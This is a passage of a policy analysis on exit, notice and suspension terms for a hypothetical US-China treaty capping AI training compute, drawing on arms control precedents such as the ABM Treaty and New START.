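### How exit terms affect belief at signature

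Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that the right to leave a treaty is a kind of insurance. States that have it will join treaties they would otherwise avoid, and may promise more in them. But a state can also leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and a partner that expects this has less reason to spend money on complying. Strict exit terms discourage such exits and threats, but if the terms are too strict, states may refuse to sign, or may break the treaty instead of leaving it.

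A new American president who opposed the example cap could give notice of withdrawal on taking office on 20 January 2029. With four months' notice, the cap would bind the United States for 323 days, much less than the 547 days between signature and taking effect. With 12 months' notice, it would bind the United States for 568 days. A Chinese official deciding in 2027 whether to cancel a large training project would want to know which notice period applied.

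Notice periods tend to be longer when each party would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found this pattern among 86 international agreements, according to Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. Peacock and colleagues also found that, between 2004 and 2014, states were more likely to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods, although few treaties had them. Long notice may attract states because it protects them from a partner's sudden departure.

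In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), states should cooperate less from the start if one of them might later leave. If that holds for AI, two states that could each leave easily would settle for a higher cap.

Withdrawals are fairly rare. Helfer counted 1,547 from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. But he left out bilateral treaties, which end when either party leaves. Galbraith (2018) observed that American presidents could legally leave most major agreements but had seldom done so. That record is no longer very reassuring, because President Trump has since taken the United States out of two arms control treaties and the World Health Organization, and has ordered its withdrawal from the UN climate convention.

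Negotiators could omit a withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention then presumes that a party cannot leave, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that the default notice period in those cases is 12 months. But governments have left treaties without withdrawal clauses anyway. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, when it had no such clause, and rejoined within a few years. Their absence did little lasting damage, but a state that left an AI cap for a few years would still have the models it had trained in that time when it rejoined.

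### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles so that neither country could expect to escape retaliation for a nuclear attack. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had jeopardized its supreme interests. Many arms control treaties have similar wording. A state that wants to leave has to give a reason, but it judges for itself whether such events have occurred.

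President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states" and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. The Pentagon had postponed some tests that autumn because they might have violated the treaty, and the United States kept to its terms until it ended on 13 June 2002. Two days later, officials broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska.

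Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. He had reason to be calm, because building the forbidden system took much longer than the six-month notice period. The United States did not install its first interceptor in Alaska until July 2004, and it had only 44 interceptors by the end of 2017, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russia used the time to develop new weapons, which Putin presented in 2018 as a response to the withdrawal. By contrast, an AI developer could exceed the example cap within weeks or months of the AI treaty's end, so most of the other side's warning would have to come from the notice period.

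### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and a total of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. They extended the treaty in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

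In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START and accused the United States of violations. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia refused inspections and stopped sending data about its forces but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

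Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal because it let Russia drop the duties it disliked without giving three months' notice, while the limits on American forces stayed in place. The United States became less certain that Russia was keeping its promise. An American compliance report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, concluded that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024.

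In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but did not accept it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had already used the one extension it allowed, so they would have needed a new agreement to keep its limits binding.

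That week, American and Russian negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates agreed that new arms control talks should start quickly (Africanews, *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires*, 2026). On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would observe the old limits as long as it saw the United States doing so (Associated Press, 2026). Negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal deal to keep the limits for at least six months (PBS, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). But on 16 February Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said he knew of no such agreement (Libertarian Institute, *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance*, 2026).

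Trump wanted China included in any new nuclear arms treaty, but Beijing refused. His first administration's attempt to bring China into arms control talks had already failed in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judged that Washington and Moscow both seemed ready to deploy more weapons.

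The United States and Russia had known since 2021 when New START would end, but they still had not agreed on a replacement by then. A fixed expiry date favours whichever state wants the limits to end, because that state only has to wait.

### Conditions for relaxing an AI limit

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) is the most detailed study of how an AI limit should end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute, and that some countries outside the agreement have weaker AI developers. He calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and a condition that ends the agreement permanently a termination condition.

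Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties to see how they handle this. The table shows the terms of most of them.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | No end date | Six months |
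| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No end date | Three months |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four years |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with one extension of up to five | Three months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | No end date | One year |

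None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies the conditions under which its limits would become unnecessary. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. This is a serious omission for an AI cap, because the benefits of more capable models would give every party a reason to ask when the cap will rise.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in descending order of weight: accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents try to prevent anyone from meeting it. The sovereignty criterion is whether states keep enough sovereignty, including a plausible way out. A verifiable condition leaves little room for argument about whether the parties have met it, and one with precedent has worked in earlier treaties.

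| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
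| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A treaty could relax its cap after a fixed time, after a period without serious AI incidents, or once states form a joint AI project. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers who expect the cap to end can spend its last year preparing to scale up quickly. A period without serious incidents is weak evidence that larger models are safe, since it would involve only models within the cap. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. A joint project would reduce competition, but any state whose participation the treaty required could keep the cap in force by refusing to join.

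Preparedness means progress in making AI systems safe and helping society cope with them. Finke rates only this condition as highly accurate, but nobody has a reliable test for it. In one experiment he discusses, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its cap too soon.

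Finke therefore recommends that the parties wait to set the conditions for relaxing the cap. They would set up an organization at the start, with five years to propose conditions covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. Any party could leave earlier on four months' notice, but only after extraordinary events.

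Five years of research would probably produce better conditions than diplomats could write today. But an extension needs the parties' agreement, so a state that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse to extend it. Finke suggests that the consent of some signatories might be enough, but that would not help when there are only two. For the example cap, it would be safer to have no end date and raise the limit only when both states agree. A state could then keep the cap in place by refusing every change, and the other could respond by giving notice.

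A fixed cap would also relax by itself during those five years. If training efficiency improved three- to sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, the cap would weaken by a factor of 243 to 7,776. Relaxation conditions would matter only if the two states had been lowering the cap to keep up with those gains.

### Four months' notice or twelve

Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. If a state leaving the example cap has 24,000 chips available for a run of 10^26 FLOP, its breakout time is 120 days.

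| Notice | Run finished if it starts on the day of notice | Run finished if it starts when the notice ends |
|---|---|---|
| Four months (120 days) | Day 120, as the notice ends | Day 240 |
| Twelve months (365 days) | Day 120, with 245 days of notice left | Day 485 |

If a withdrawing state waits until its notice period ends to start a four-month training run, four months' notice gives its rival about eight months to prepare. Twelve months' notice gives the rival about 16 months, enough to build data centres or negotiate a new deal. A state that starts the run on the day it gives notice finishes in four months under either period. Under twelve months' notice, however, it would still be bound when the run passed the cap, so its rival could treat the run as a breach.

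The four-month case has a loophole. The run reaches the 10^26 FLOP cap only at the end, so a state could start training on the day it gave notice and pass the cap just after the notice expired, without breaking the treaty. With 12 months' notice, it could train to just below the cap, save the model and finish training once the notice expired. The treaty should therefore bar both states from training any model past a lower level, say 10^25 FLOP, once either has given notice. With 24,000 chips, a state would then have at least 108 days of training left when the notice expired.

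Inspectors would have to enforce this freeze, but they would know from the notice where to concentrate. If extra visits raised the chance of detecting an illegal run from 20 to 50 per cent a month, the chance of catching it within four months would rise from 59 to 94 per cent.

States can still use the notice period to prepare. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it flight-tested a missile of a kind the treaty had banned. An AI developer could similarly use the notice period to equip its data centres and test its code on small models. With 96,000 chips ready, it would need only a month to reach the cap, so the total warning would fall to about five months under the shorter notice period and 13 under the longer one.

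Finke chose a four-month notice period with a different danger in mind, that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match the signatories and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months. If training took another four, the outsider would finish after eight months. A signatory that gave four months' notice when construction began would finish at the same time, while one that had to give 12 months' notice would finish eight months later.

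The risk that a country outside the treaty catches up is a good argument for short notice if each party has to respond alone. But the United States and China could agree to raise or suspend the cap together at any time, without notice. They might not agree if the outsider were allied with one of them. If an American ally were catching up, for example, Washington might refuse to release Beijing from the cap, and Beijing would want a quick way out. A treaty with 12 months' notice could shorten the period to four months if inspectors confirmed that a third country was preparing a training run above the cap.

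Neither notice period would help before July 2028, because a state that has only signed can disown its signature without notice. A standstill covering the interim period would need its own notice clause.

### Giving up the chips in order to leave

The Scher draft also requires a state that leaves to help ensure that it cannot build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every intellectual task. Under *Article XV* of the version published to accompany the book If Anyone Builds It, the state must hand over or permanently disable its larger groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips during the 12 months. After it leaves, the remaining parties can still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. According to MIRI's summary, their options would range from trade restrictions to cyber or military attacks as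 a last resort.

A state that left the treaty would thus still be bound by the prohibition. This follows from the draft's premise that a superintelligence built anywhere would probably kill everyone. If so, no state should be able to gain the right to build one by giving notice of withdrawal.

The United States and China would probably not accept these terms now. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so a state that gave up a million would lose roughly $31 billion in hardware, along with the services that ran on it. A government would normally give notice because it believed its vital interests were in danger, often from the other party, and it would then have to give up its chips while its rival kept its own. Breaking the agreement without notice would look more attractive, since the government would keep its chips and the likely penalties would be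 similar. Helfer describes this risk in exit terms that are too strict.

A great power might agree anyway. Finke expects governments that take the danger more seriously to care less about sovereignty, as when states accepted international nuclear inspections that would once have seemed intolerable. A leader who did not expect to leave the agreement might also see the clause mainly as a restraint on the rival. But enforcement would still be a problem, because each of the two powers would have a veto on the draft's Executive Council. If one refused to surrender its chips, only the other's own strength could force it to.

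Terms that let suppliers take back equipment after a withdrawal are more realistic for countries that join later and depend on imported chips. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve this right in case a country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chip exporters could write similar terms into their contracts. The importing countries would have reason to resent a rule that the two largest powers had not accepted.

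### Alternatives to leaving outright

Russia's suspension of New START suggests that a state with a grievance may suspend a treaty even if the text does not allow it. Negotiators could therefore permit suspension in stages. A state that had made a formal complaint might be allowed to pause the next reduction in the training cap after 30 days and to train somewhat larger models after 90. Inspections would continue throughout, so that each side could see how far the other had departed from the limits.

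After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped observing the deal's limits in five announced steps between May 2019 and January 2020, while international inspectors continued to report on its programme. Other governments had time to respond to each step, but the United States did not return to the deal. Staged suspension also suits AI less well than uranium, which a country can dilute or ship abroad if talks succeed. A model trained during a suspension will still exist afterwards, so larger training runs should be allowed only in the last stage.

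Reciprocal release frees one state from the cap when the other breaks it. The Vienna Convention allows this after a material breach but normally requires at least three months' notice, enough time for a developer with 96,000 chips to complete three runs at the cap. The AI treaty could instead release the other state as soon as inspectors confirmed a violation, but then a mistaken finding could end the cap in a day.

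A matched release would do less damage. If one state trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the other could use up to that amount. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 had a similar provision, the escalator clause. Japan had refused to join and would not reveal its plans for new battleships, so in 1938 the three countries used the clause to raise their limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. This kept a ceiling in place, though only until the war.

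The two states could also discourage withdrawal by attaching benefits to membership, such as access to foreign chips or shared safety research. Everyone would know about an open withdrawal, so the chance of detection in the earlier test is 1. If a state gained 10 by leaving and lost 2 at home, benefits worth 8 would be enough to keep it in. The other side would have to be able to take these benefits away. Chips already delivered are hard to recover, so it would be better to rent out computing time in a third country and stop the service if the state left. This would restrain China more than the United States, which already has most of the chips.

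Of these remedies, matched release is the most useful for the example cap because it keeps a limit in place after a violation and lets either state respond without waiting for permission. It would work best alongside 12 months' notice, with a freeze on large runs and continued inspections until the notice period ends.

The treaty should also require a state that cancels its withdrawal notice to wait the full 12 months if it gives notice again. In March 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it had only one day left to wait.
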